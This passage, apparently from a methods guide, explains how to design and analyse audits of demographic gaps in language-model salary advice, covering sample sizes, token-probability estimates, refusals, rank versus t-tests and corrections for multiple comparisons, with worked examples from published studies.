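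The analysis has to use the pairing too, either by computing the gap within each biography or by including biographies in a mixed model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, used 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés per model, four for each of 6,006 job postings. Its confidence intervals come from resampling whole postings, which accounts for similarity between pairs that share a posting but not, by itself, between pairs that share a name.

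Names are harder to pair, but the auditor can match them on birth decade and popularity, which removes the variation due to those traits. If the cue is a pronoun, both versions of the prompt can use the same gender-neutral name or no name. The result then describes the model's response to pronouns.

### Reading the salary from token probabilities

Calculating the expected salary from token probabilities removes run noise. With the assumed figures, the auditor would then need 63 names per group to detect a 1% gap, rather than 1,067 with one sampled answer each.

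The calculation has to cover every token of the answer. If a model writes 95,000 as the tokens "95", "," and "000", the probability of that answer is the probability of "95", times the probability of a comma after "95", times the probability of "000" after both, times the probability that the model then stops. Without the last factor, the probability calculated for an answer of 95 would also include longer answers that begin with "95", such as 95,000.

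Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this method to find how likely models are to pick each whole number when asked for a random one. For each number, Ansari added the probabilities of two spellings, with and without a space in front, because the two can differ greatly. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one small model. The most common number had a calculated probability of 0.579 and made up 0.587 of the sample.

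Ansari needed at most 200 short calculations per prompt for the numbers from 1 to 100. Salaries from $50,000 to $150,000 in steps of $1,000 give 101 figures, and each can be written in four ways (for example, $95,000, 95,000, 95000 or $95K), so one prompt needs 404 calculations. Adding up the probabilities shows how likely the model is to give an answer that isn't on the list, such as $97,500. The method needs fewer names but may not reduce computing time.

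With a commercial model, the auditor may see only a few of the most likely tokens at each step. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes rebuilding two-digit numbers from the five most likely tokens at each position and leaving out cases where these covered less than 90% of the probability. For salaries, the auditor would also have to request some probabilities separately. If the model has written 95,000, the list for the second token gives the probabilities after "95" but not after "90".

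The right procedure also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. According to *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), the Llama 2 models encode each digit separately, while the other models tested do not. Averaging the most likely tokens can fail if nobody checks that they are all numbers. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) reports that averaging the top five tokens failed because some were not.

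This method works poorly with models that reason before answering. In 99.97% of cases, one of Ansari's models began with a marker that opens its reasoning, so the probability of an immediate number was practically zero. Ansari turned the reasoning off, but doing so means the auditor no longer tests the model as most people use it. The method is most practical for models that the auditor can run directly and that answer without reasoning, while sampling is simpler and safer for other models.

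### Planning from a pilot

These sample sizes depend on the assumed 2% and 8%, which a real audit would have to replace with estimates. Miller suggests estimating the variances from earlier data with many answers per question. If no such data exist, the auditor can run a small pilot audit with several repeats per name.

A pilot measures run noise well but variation between names poorly. A pilot with 20 names in each of two groups and ten repeats per name takes 400 queries. If the assumed figures are correct, the names' averages should have a variance of about 10.4, of which 6.4 is run noise and 4 is variation between names. With only 40 names, a 95% interval for that variance is about 6.9 to 17.3. After subtracting the run noise, the standard deviation between names could be from 0.7% to 3.3%.

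This uncertainty matters much more when the auditor queries each name many times. To detect a 1% gap with ten repeats per name, the auditor would need between about 110 and 270 names per group, depending on where in that range the true value lies. With one query per name, the auditor would need about 1,010 to 1,170, a narrower range in relative terms because run noise dominates and the pilot measured it well. Using many names once each is therefore safer, and it also takes fewer queries in total.

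More elaborate plans give extra queries to the items that need them most. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 answers per model configuration between new tasks and repeats on a programming test, and got a median confidence interval 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling. But *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites statistical work from 2024 in which an allocation based on a small pilot could be less efficient than an even split, because the pilot's variance estimates were so noisy. A salary auditor with a small pilot should probably split the queries evenly.

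The auditor should choose the smallest gap that would matter and plan the audit to detect it, rather than plan for the gap the pilot found. The pilot's estimate is very noisy, and if it happened to be 5%, an audit planned around it would be far too small to find a true gap of 2%.

### The 2026 protocol for repeated queries

Żatuchin recommends a pilot of ten runs, followed by this number of repeats for each prompt:

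repeats = 4 × run variance / variance between prompts

With that many repeats, 80% of the variance among the prompts' averages reflects real differences between prompts, and the other 20% is noise between runs. This is a sensible target for finding out which prompts make a model recommend more brands, but the wrong one for measuring a gap between groups.

In a salary audit, with names in place of prompts, the rule gives 4 × 64/4 = 64 repeats per name. With 40 names, that takes 2,560 queries per group and can detect a gap of 1.4%. Spreading the same number of queries over 320 names, with eight repeats each, can detect a gap of 0.8%. The rule also wrongly increases the number of repeats as names become more alike, even though the gap between the groups becomes easier to detect. If names differed by only 0.5%, it would give 1,024 repeats per name.

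Żatuchin tells auditors to plan comparisons between two conditions separately, and simulated such comparisons for one model and one prompt. With five runs per condition, a common test detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs. But "large" here means roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which would be 6.4% of salary if the standard deviation between runs is 8%. A 2% gap would then be a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting it with the same power would take about 251 runs per condition, and the result would still apply only to the two prompts compared.

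Born and colleagues found gaps of 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations in current models. Detecting gaps of that size would take between 50 and 800 answers per group, or more if answers also vary from name to name. So 15 to 25 runs would be too few for any of the four models they tested.

The protocol's history is also a reason not to copy its numbers. The first version recommended fixed tiers, such as 10 to 12 runs for a confirmatory study. Żatuchin withdrew them after discovering that the results behind them came from a synthetic data generator instead of the study's data. In the corrected analysis, one or two runs were enough to tell apart 250 different questions. Telling apart five versions of the same question required an estimated 56 runs, with a lower bound of 19 and no finite upper bound. A name audit is closer to the second case because its prompts are nearly identical.

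The general method of estimating variances in a pilot and projecting from them has better support. Żatuchin tested it on three data sets that other teams had collected for unrelated purposes, such as giving models political orientation tests. In 37 of 39 cases, predictions from the first ten runs came close to the reliability observed with more runs. All the brand data come from Żatuchin's own research group, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells a product based on the protocol.

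### Simulating the audit before running it

The 2.8 rule needs a standard error, and the short formula for the standard error covers only simple designs. Real audits often pair each name with each biography, and their data often include salaries that cluster at round figures and some refusals. In these cases, the auditor can estimate power by simulation. A program generates an artificial audit with a chosen gap and plausible variances, runs the planned analysis, and records whether the gap is significant. After 1,000 rounds, the share of significant results is the estimated power, accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points if the power is near 80%.

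When the design is balanced, a longer formula can be used to check the program. Suppose each group has 40 names, each name is paired with the same 20 biographies, and the gap varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 1%. With the same name and run variation as before, the variance of the estimated gap is 2 × 2²/40 + 1²/20 + 2 × 8²/800 = 0.41. The minimum detectable gap is then 1.8%, so a simulation with a true gap of 1.8% should give power of about 80%.

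The auditor should also run the simulation with a gap of zero. About 5% of the artificial audits should then come out significant. A much higher share means the analysis is faulty, for example because a mixed model lacks a term for names. The auditor can find this out before paying for any queries.

### Fixing the main comparison in advance

The sample size needed also depends on which comparison matters most to the auditor. With 40 names per group and one query per name, the minimum detectable gap in a single occupation is 5.2%. Averaging over 28 occupations with the same names lowers it to between 1.0% and 1.6%. The higher figure applies if a name that gets low offers in one occupation gets equally low offers in all the others, and the lower figure applies if a name's deviations in different occupations are unrelated to each other. An auditor with a limited budget could make the average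 gap the main comparison and treat the gaps in single occupations as exploratory.

Auditors have to choose which comparison to test before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever occupation, group or model shows the largest gap, and the 5% false alarm rate no longer applies. Preregistration prevents this by putting a dated plan on public record. Born and colleagues used their first study to form hypotheses and build a list of job benefits, then preregistered their second.

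A useful plan specifies the model version, the cue, the full list of names and prompts, the number of repeats, the main comparison, the exact analysis, and how the auditor will treat refusals and answers that give a salary range. It should also specify when data collection ends, because adding queries is easy. If an auditor tests the data after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

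## Testing the gap in one occupation

A widely reported gap in AI salary advice comes from two answers. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's o3 model suggested a woman ask for $280,000 and a man ask for $400,000. Ivan Yamshchikov, a co-author of the study the article covers, said the two prompts differed by only two letters.

One answer per prompt doesn't show how much the answers vary, so nobody can calculate a standard error from this pair. Suppose there is no true gap. If o3's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of $20,000, two of them will almost never be $120,000 apart. If the standard deviation is $43,000, or about 13% of the average of the two salaries, they will be that far apart 5% of the time. Someone who tried ten pairs would then have a 22% chance of seeing the man that far ahead in at least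 one. The article doesn't report how much o3's answers vary between runs or how many pairs the researchers tried. o3 also reasons before it answers, which can make its answers vary a lot.

Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* describes sending o3 the prompt once for each gender and getting a higher figure for the woman. This is equally weak evidence in the other direction, as the blogger acknowledges.

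The pair does not come from the published experiment. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, none of them o3, and the salary axes of its charts have no label above $150,000. The press release from the university, THWS, *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), doesn't mention the pair either. The article credits screenshots of the two answers to Yamshchikov, so they were probably a separate demonstration.

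### The published experiment

Sorokovikova and colleagues tested salary advice to job applicants. In each prompt, the user stated a persona (for example, being female), said they were applying for a junior or senior specialist job in Denver, Colorado, in 2024, and asked what annual base salary to request as an initial offer. The user told the model to reply with only a dollar value. The jobs were in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and social sciences. The researchers chose Denver because it has a wide range of employers, unlike the San Francisco Bay Area, where technology salaries are very high.

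Each prompt had ten versions. One had no persona, and the others described the user as male or female, as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, or as an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. The researchers sent every version 30 times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 3,000 answers per model. They report salaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus, all 2024 models that are now long out of date.

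To compare two personas they used the Mann-Whitney test, which works on the ranking of the answers. For three or more they used its extension, the Kruskal-Wallis test. Their charts mark with a star each combination of model, field and level in which the personas differed significantly. With four models and two levels, each field has eight combinations:

| Field | Women and men differ | Ethnic groups differ | Migrant types differ |
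|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Law | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Business administration | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Social sciences | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Engineering | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| All fields | 12 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

Sorokovikova and colleagues describe some salaries for women as substantially lower than those for men. They also found lower figures for people of colour and Hispanic applicants, higher ones for expatriates and mostly lower ones for refugees. Across all pairs of personas, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant. The difference between women and men was significant in 12 of 40 combinations, nine of them for senior jobs, so the press release is too strong in calling the disadvantage for women consistent.

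The researchers then compared a male Asian expatriate, who combined the traits with the highest average salaries, with a female Hispanic refugee, who combined those with the lowest. The man's salary was significantly higher in 35 of 40 combinations. They collected new answers for this comparison, so luck in the first round cannot explain the gap. Migrant type probably accounts for much of it, since it mattered almost everywhere on its own.

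When they repeated the main experiment at a temperature of 0.1, women and men differed significantly in 8 of 40 combinations, with only one in medicine and three in engineering. Only four combinations showed a significant difference at both temperatures. Press coverage ranked law and medicine as the fields with the widest gaps, but at least medicine's ranking seems to depend on the temperature.

### What 30 repeats can establish

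If the conclusion is only about these two prompts, each of the 30 answers to a prompt counts as a separate observation. A significant difference means the model answers this request differently when the user claims to be female than when the user claims to be male. Because the prompt states the gender directly, the result also can't depend on the choice of name.

More repeats would make this conclusion more certain, but it would still apply only to one sentence about gender, one city and one reply format. When the Birchtree blogger asked o3 to explain its answer, the reply included advice that the woman ask for 5% to 10% more than the local 75th percentile to offset the pay gap that women face. Changing the reply format may therefore change the gap.

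### A worked t-test

Suppose an auditor sends two such prompts 30 times each. The man's answers average $150,000 and the woman's $145,500, a gap of 3%, and both sets have a standard deviation of $12,000. The standard error of the gap is

√(12,000²/30 + 12,000²/30) = $3,098.

The t-test divides the gap by its standard error, which gives t = 4,500 / 3,098 = 1.45. It then compares t with the t distribution, which is slightly wider than the normal distribution because the auditor estimated the standard deviation from the same answers. With 60 answers, a result is significant at the 5% threshold if t is above 2.00, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. Here the p-value is about 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −$1,700 to $10,700 (about −1% to +7%).

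This result neither shows bias nor excludes it. If the true gap were 3%, an audit of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time. The auditor would need 112 answers per prompt for 80% power, which costs very little for a single pair of prompts. The best response is to run a new audit of that size rather than add answers to the old one until p falls below 0.05.

Welch's t-test does not assume that both sets of answers have the same standard deviation. It gives nearly the same result here, but it is the safer default because a model's answers may vary more for one group than for the other.

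### Round numbers, ties and outliers

In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 to suggest an opening salary offer for a programme manager at Google. They varied the candidate's pronouns, university and major, and collected 395,200 answers at a cost of $107.60. The models tended to recommend salaries in steps of $5,000.

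The median can be misleading when it can only move in steps of $5,000, because it will either miss a gap of one or two percent or exaggerate it. When the prompt came from the employee, GPT-4 recommended $1,324 more on average for "he" than for "she", but the two medians were equal. GPT-4o had a smaller average gap of $809, yet its medians were $5,000 apart. Of the 30 significant differences between pronouns, 16 came with equal medians.

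Geiger and colleagues used rank tests because the salaries were not normally distributed and varied more in some groups than in others, but neither problem requires one. With about 12,350 answers for each pronoun, model and type of prompt, the average is very close to normally distributed, and Welch's t-test can handle the unequal spread. Rank tests also measure something other than the difference in means, which matters when a few answers are far from the rest.

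The Mann-Whitney test compares every answer for the man with every answer for the woman and counts how often the man's is higher, with a tie counting as half. Two sets of 30 make 900 comparisons, so the expected count is 450 if the two prompts get the same answers. Ties make the count vary less, and the software has to correct for this. An invented example shows how far the result can be from a comparison of means:

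| Answer | Man's prompt | Woman's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $145,000 | 20 times | 8 times |
| $150,000 | 7 times | 22 times |
| $250,000 | 3 times | never |
| Mean | $156,667 | $148,667 |
| Median | $145,000 | $150,000 |

The man's mean is $8,000 higher, a gap of 5.1%, but Welch's t-test gives a p-value of 0.18. The Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of about 0.01, in favour of the woman. Both calculations are correct. The woman usually gets the better advice, but three answers raise the man's mean above hers.

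In salary audits, the percentage gap is a difference between means, so the test should also compare means. An auditor who cares more about the typical applicant can use the Mann-Whitney test, but should not put its p-value next to a gap in means. The charts by Sorokovikova and colleagues can cause this confusion because they plot means and standard deviations, but their significance stars come from rank tests. A star indicates that one set of answers tends to rank higher, and that set usually, but not always, has the higher mean.

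A permutation test can compare means without assuming any particular distribution. The auditor randomly splits the 60 answers into two new groups of 30, records the gap between their means, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one. It is about 0.24 in the example because a gap that large almost always requires all three $250,000 answers to land in the same group, which happens in 24% of random splits. The test works well with ties. Strictly, it tests whether the two prompts get the same distribution of answers, so a difference in spread can also affect the result.

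The auditor can calculate a confidence interval with the bootstrap, by drawing 30 answers at random from each real set, with repeats allowed, and calculating the gap. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the gaps is the interval, here about −$2,000 to $21,000. It is lopsided because the number of $250,000 answers varies from draw to draw. With roughly normal data and 30 answers per group, an interval calculated this way is about 4% narrower than the t-test's, so it slightly overstates the precision.

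Some auditors take the logarithm of each salary before running a t-test. The difference then converts directly to a percentage, and high outliers have less influence. In the example, the gap shrinks from 5.1% to 3.7%, and p is about 0.22. The 3.7% is a gap between geometric means, not arithmetic means, and the audit report should say so. If there are no outliers and salaries vary by only about 8%, taking logarithms hardly changes the result.

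None of these methods can correct for outliers that are missing from the sample. Suppose a model usually recommends $150,000 to men but recommends $250,000 in 5% of its answers. This raises the men's average by $5,000, or about 3%, which is as large as many published gaps. Yet a sample of 30 answers will include no $250,000 recommendation about 21% of the time. If outliers do occur, the auditor should first check the original text, since the software may have misread a monthly salary or a range. Outliers that the model actually recommended should stay in the main analysis, and a second analysis without them can show how much they affect the gap.

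The plan made before the audit should also name the test. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that outcome measures be fixed in advance to avoid false positives. Running four tests and reporting the lowest p-value also produces false positives. Welch's t-test is a reasonable main analysis, with a permutation test as a check. When a model gives only a few different figures, a table of counts like the one above is more informative than either test.

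### Whether 30 answers are enough for a t-test

The t-test relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent answers is approximately normally distributed even if the individual answers are not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many evaluations are too small for this approximation. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often the confidence intervals contained the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

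All their simulations used right-or-wrong scores or measures derived from them, and some of the problems are specific to such scores. If a model gets all 20 questions right, its standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the model could never make a mistake. Salaries spread over many values don't have this problem. For normally distributed salaries with 30 answers per group, even the cruder interval that uses 1.96 contains the true gap about 94.5% of the time. It can contain the true gap less often when salaries are skewed, but if both prompts produce similarly skewed answers, the skew largely cancels when the auditor subtracts one average from the other.

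The warning applies fully to a model that uses only one or two figures. If it always answers $95,000 or $100,000, the gap is $5,000 times the difference between the two proportions of $100,000 answers, and the answers are statistically the same as right-or-wrong scores. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two proportions in small samples and provide short code to calculate them.

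If both prompts return $95,000 all 30 times, the gap and its standard error are both zero, but that doesn't prove the prompts are equivalent. A model that answers $105,000 to one prompt 9.5% of the time would still return $95,000 in all 30 runs of that prompt about one time in twenty. An auditor could therefore miss a gap of $950, or 1%.

The results for grouped questions probably carry over to name audits. In small samples, even clustered standard errors did not give correct intervals. With ten names per group, a t-test on the 20 name averages is safer, and its two-sided 5% threshold is 2.10.

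*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a more optimistic rule, that t-tests are justified from 100 answers per condition if the skew is moderate. The rule is based on an upper bound of 0.095 on the error of the normal approximation. An error that large in each tail could raise the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 24%, though the real error is usually far smaller. A simulation based on the auditor's own pilot answers would be a better guide than either rule.

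### Refusals and answers without a clear figure

Models sometimes refuse to name a salary. Geiger and colleagues counted every response without a dollar value as a refusal and left it out of the analysis. The oldest of their four models refused 2.8% of the employee prompts, while the three newer ones almost never refused. The paper's refusal table gives rates by model and type of prompt, but not by pronoun.

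Leaving out refusals can distort a salary gap if they are more common for one group. Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts with women's names, and would have recommended salaries 20% lower for those prompts than for the women's prompts it answered. Dropping the refusals then raises the women's average by about 2%, enough to hide a typical gap. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of models that guess people's demographic group from their names, attributes refusals to safety training and to uncertainty about a name, which is a reason to expect more refusals for ambiguous names and for some groups.

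Refusal rates can differ widely between groups. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B played survey respondents answering questions about abortion. It refused at least once for 8.1% of White personas and for 75% of those whose race was listed as "Other". In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked the same model about people with mental health conditions, such as whether it would rent them a room. It refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Two other models never refused. The differences are likely to be smaller for a plain salary question, which is less sensitive, but an auditor can easily compare refusal rates between groups.

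The refusal count depends on how the software recognises a refusal. In a second experiment, Kashif and colleagues first counted 71 refusals, with a rate 1.15 times as high for North Koreans as for Americans. Their filter had missed 20 refusals that contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Including these raised the count to 91 and the ratio to 1.76. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers, and counting answers that begin with a disclaimer as a third category.

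An auditor can test refusals like any other outcome. Six refusals in 30 for one prompt and none in 30 for the other would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Unless the auditor records every attempt, resending a prompt until the model gives a number hides this difference.

An audit also needs a rule for turning a salary range into a single number. Geiger and colleagues averaged all the dollar values in a response, so a range of $90,000 to $110,000 became $100,000. The rule can change the gap, because models may give one group wider ranges. Born and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended ranges $60,596 wide to men and $53,704 wide to women. Recording the top of each range instead of the middle would add about $3,400 to the gap, and recording the bottom would subtract as much.

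A simple way to check how much missing answers could change the gap is to fill them in with extreme but plausible values. In the worked t-test, suppose three of the woman's 30 answers were refusals and the other 27 averaged $145,500. If the missing answers were all $120,000, the gap would be 4.7%. If they were all $180,000, it would be 0.7%.

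## Testing many occupations and groups at once

An auditor who tests 28 occupations at the 5% threshold risks a false alarm in each one. If no occupation has a true gap and the tests are independent, the auditor has a 76% chance (1 − 0.95²⁸) of finding at least one significant gap, and will find 1.4 on average.

Nghiem and colleagues ran 28 such tests on each language model in the version of their audit without biographies. GPT-3.5 showed a significant gender gap in four occupations. Chance alone would produce four or more about 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 also offered women more in three of them (attorney, DJ and physician) and less only for composers, so this is very weak evidence of bias against women. Llama 3 showed a significant gap in 12 occupations and offered women less in 11 of them. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 12 or more significant gaps about once in 300 million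 audits.

That last figure is too extreme, because the tests are not independent. Nghiem and colleagues used the same 320 names in every occupation. If the women's list happens to include several names that get low salaries from a model whatever the job, all 28 gaps shift together. False findings still average 1.4 per audit, but they cluster, so more audits have none and more have many. If the test results for any two occupations had a correlation of 0.5, four or more false findings would occur in about 12% of audits, and 12 or more in about 1%. Chance would then still be an unlikely explanation for Llama 3's result, but a plausible one for GPT-3.5's.

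The auditor can get the right probability without new queries by shuffling the gender labels among the names within each racial group and rerunning all 28 tests. Each name keeps its own salaries in all the occupations, so the shuffled data have the same dependence between occupations as the real data. The p-value for a count of 12 is the share of 1,000 shuffles that give at least 12 significant occupations.

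### A table of 392 tests

The version with biographies involved many more tests, 392 in all, because Nghiem and colleagues compared seven groups with White men in 28 occupations on two language models. If no gap were real, about 20 of the tests would be significant by chance. The published table has figures in 226 cells, 107 for GPT-3.5 and 119 for Llama 3, so chance would explain at most about 9% of those figures.

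The comparison of 226 with 20 holds only if the standard errors are right, and they may be too small because the analysis had no term for names. In the earlier example of that mistake, the reported standard error was 0.22% and the correct one was 0.49%. If the standard errors here were too small by the same factor, each test would have a 37% chance of a false alarm, and about 145 of the 392 cells would be significant even if there were no true gaps. The real number could be much lower, but nobody has published how much the names differ.

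The seven gaps in each occupation also share a reference group. If the 40 White men's names happen to get low offers for dentists, all seven other groups appear to get more. So seven filled cells in one row are weaker evidence than seven separate findings.

### Why "up to" figures are large

Auditors often summarise their results by the largest gap, as in "salaries differ by up to 5%". The largest of many estimates is usually far from zero even if the model is unbiased, and it gets larger as the auditor estimates more gaps. The table below gives the median size of the largest gap, in either direction, assuming an unbiased model, independent gaps, and the standard error of 1.34% from the invented audit with 40 names per group and two repeats.

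| Number of gaps estimated | Largest gap in a typical unbiased audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 3.0% |
| 196 | 3.9% |
| 392 | 4.2% |

An audit that tests one language model on 28 occupations and seven comparisons has 196 gaps, so with this standard error, a headline of "up to 4%" would be compatible with no bias. Only 5% of unbiased audits would have a largest gap above 4.9%, so 4.9% would be a fairer threshold than zero. When gaps are correlated, the auditor can find the threshold by shuffling the names as before and recording the largest gap each time.

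The difference between the best-paid and worst-paid of eight groups is also the largest of 28 pairwise differences. In an unbiased audit with a standard error of 1.34% per pair, it would average about 2.7%. The 5% difference that Nghiem and colleagues report is harder to explain this way, because they pooled all the occupations, which made their standard errors smaller.

If some occupations have noisier estimates than others, the largest gap will probably come from one of the noisier occupations. In the published table, the most extreme gaps are for rappers. Llama 3 offered Black women 5.8% more than White men and Asian women 5.8% less, and GPT-3.5 offered Hispanic women 8.0% more. Stereotypes about rappers could explain these gaps, but so could salary offers that vary more for rappers than for nurses. The table does not give standard errors, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

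### Three corrections on one list of p-values

The usual response to many tests is to demand stronger evidence from each. Suppose an auditor has tested eight occupations and sorted the p-values from smallest to largest. Three common corrections compare them with different limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
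| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.380 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without any correction, five occupations are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result, here 0.00625, to every p-value. Only one occupation passes.

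Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the second-smallest, 0.007, is below 0.05/7 (about 0.0071), but the third, 0.020, is above 0.05/6 (about 0.0083), so two occupations are significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05/8 times its rank. The largest p-value within its own limit is significant, and so are all smaller ones. Here that is the fourth, 0.024, so four occupations are significant, including the third, even though its p-value of 0.020 is above its own limit.

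Bonferroni and Holm keep the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false finding, at 5% or less. Holm never finds fewer significant gaps than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for a list of p-values. Benjamini-Hochberg instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. At a rate of 5%, a list of 20 significant gaps would contain about one false finding on average.

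Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used a related method to identify which of 108 large companies discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. They sent the companies more than 83,000 invented job applications. With the false discovery rate held at 5%, they identified 23 companies, of which about 22 should be real cases. Such a list is useful to a regulator deciding whom to investigate, because a wasted investigation is tolerable. An auditor who plans to accuse a model of underpaying women in one particular occupation should prefer Holm's method.

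The choice of correction matters less when the evidence is strong. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) applies several methods to data from an eight-site programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants. The programme's effect was significant at seven sites without a correction, at six when controlling the false discovery rate, and at five with Bonferroni.

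They also describe Bonferroni as implicitly assuming independent tests, but its guarantee holds under any dependence, because the probability of at least one false finding cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Holm's guarantee also holds under any dependence, so both methods are safe for audits that reuse names. The original Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee assumed independence, though statisticians have since extended it to some kinds of dependence.

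Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a wrong standard error. For 392 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of at least 3.83 standard errors. In the earlier example with the missing name term, 3.83 reported standard errors equal only about 1.75 correct ones. Around 32 false findings would then pass, although the correction is meant to limit the chance of even one to 5%.

### What a correction costs

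With 28 occupations, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0018, so a gap has to be 3.12 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable gap rises from 2.8 to about 3.97 standard errors, which in the invented audit is a rise from 3.8% to 5.3%. Getting back to 3.8% would take twice as many names. Without the extra names, the power to detect a true gap of 3.8% in any one occupation falls from 80% to 37%.

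How strict the correction is depends on which tests the auditor counts together, and there is no fixed rule for this. In a 2026 audit, Abeliuk and colleagues asked three models for advice in nine domains, signalling the user's gender and social status through Chilean names, and measured the tone, vocabulary and structure of the answers. In employment advice, GPT-4o mini was more positive towards users with high-status names, with a p-value below 0.001. If the auditor counts the 27 combinations of model and domain, the Bonferroni limit for this measure is 0.0019, and the result passes. The limit falls to 0.0002 if the auditor also counts ten measures, and the result may or may not pass because its p-value is given only as below 0.001.

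Abeliuk and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate when comparing individual words, but not jointly across domains, models and measures, so they ask readers to treat patterns across domains as descriptive. This is reasonable for exploratory results, as long as the auditor reports how many tests they ran.

A sensible rule is to treat all the tests that could have supported the same headline as one family. If a gap in any of 28 occupations could have supported the headline "the model underpays women in one profession", the family has 28 tests.

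### Fewer findings than chance predicts

Before asking for salary advice, Sorokovikova and colleagues tested whether a stated persona changes how well a model answers exam questions. They told the model, for example, that it was a female or a Hispanic person, and gave it 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 18 subjects. Across four models, they ran 720 tests comparing pairs of personas. Five were significant at the 5% threshold, while chance alone should produce 36.

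This can happen because the study used McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both personas get right or both get wrong. All personas saw the same questions at a temperature of 0.1, so most of their answers probably agreed. Qwen 2.5 Plus, for example, scored 96% in psychology under every persona.

If two personas differ on only five questions, the most uneven split possible is five to none. A fair coin would give a split that uneven 6.25% of the time, so the exact version of the test can't reach the 5% threshold. With ten such questions, the split has to be at least nine to one to reach it, which happens by chance only 2.1% of the time. The actual rate of false alarms was therefore well below 5% in many of the tests.

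The low count is consistent with no bias, but it doesn't rule out small differences. On those ten questions, a nine-to-one split is an eight-point difference in the total score. A test that requires a difference that large would usually miss a difference of two or three points.

Sorokovikova and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, and two of the five results stayed significant. They corrected only for the number of pairs within a persona group (one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for migrant type), separately for each subject and model. This gives 216 families of comparisons. If every family had a 5% chance of a false finding, about 11 would contain one despite the correction.

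For salary advice, by contrast, 111 of 400 pairs of personas differed significantly, compared with 20 expected by chance. Each model had between 21 and 34 significant differences out of 100 pairs, so no single model was responsible. But if all the true gaps are among these 111, up to 18% of the 111 could still be false positives, and there is no way to tell from the count which ones.

Salaries for women and men differed significantly in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, field and level, when about two would be expected by chance. Only four of those 12 were also among the eight combinations with significant differences at the lower temperature. Two unrelated lists of these lengths would share 2.4 combinations on average, and would share four or more about 17% of the time. So there is good evidence that some of these models respond differently to the two prompts, but much less evidence about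 which fields this happens in. Some of the disagreement between the lists may be real, since changing the temperature can change a gap.

### One test for all occupations

An auditor can check whether a model gives women lower salaries overall with one test instead of 28, by averaging each name's salaries over all occupations and comparing the women's averages with the men's. This test needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the plan named it in advance. It also solves the problem of shared names, because each name counts only once.

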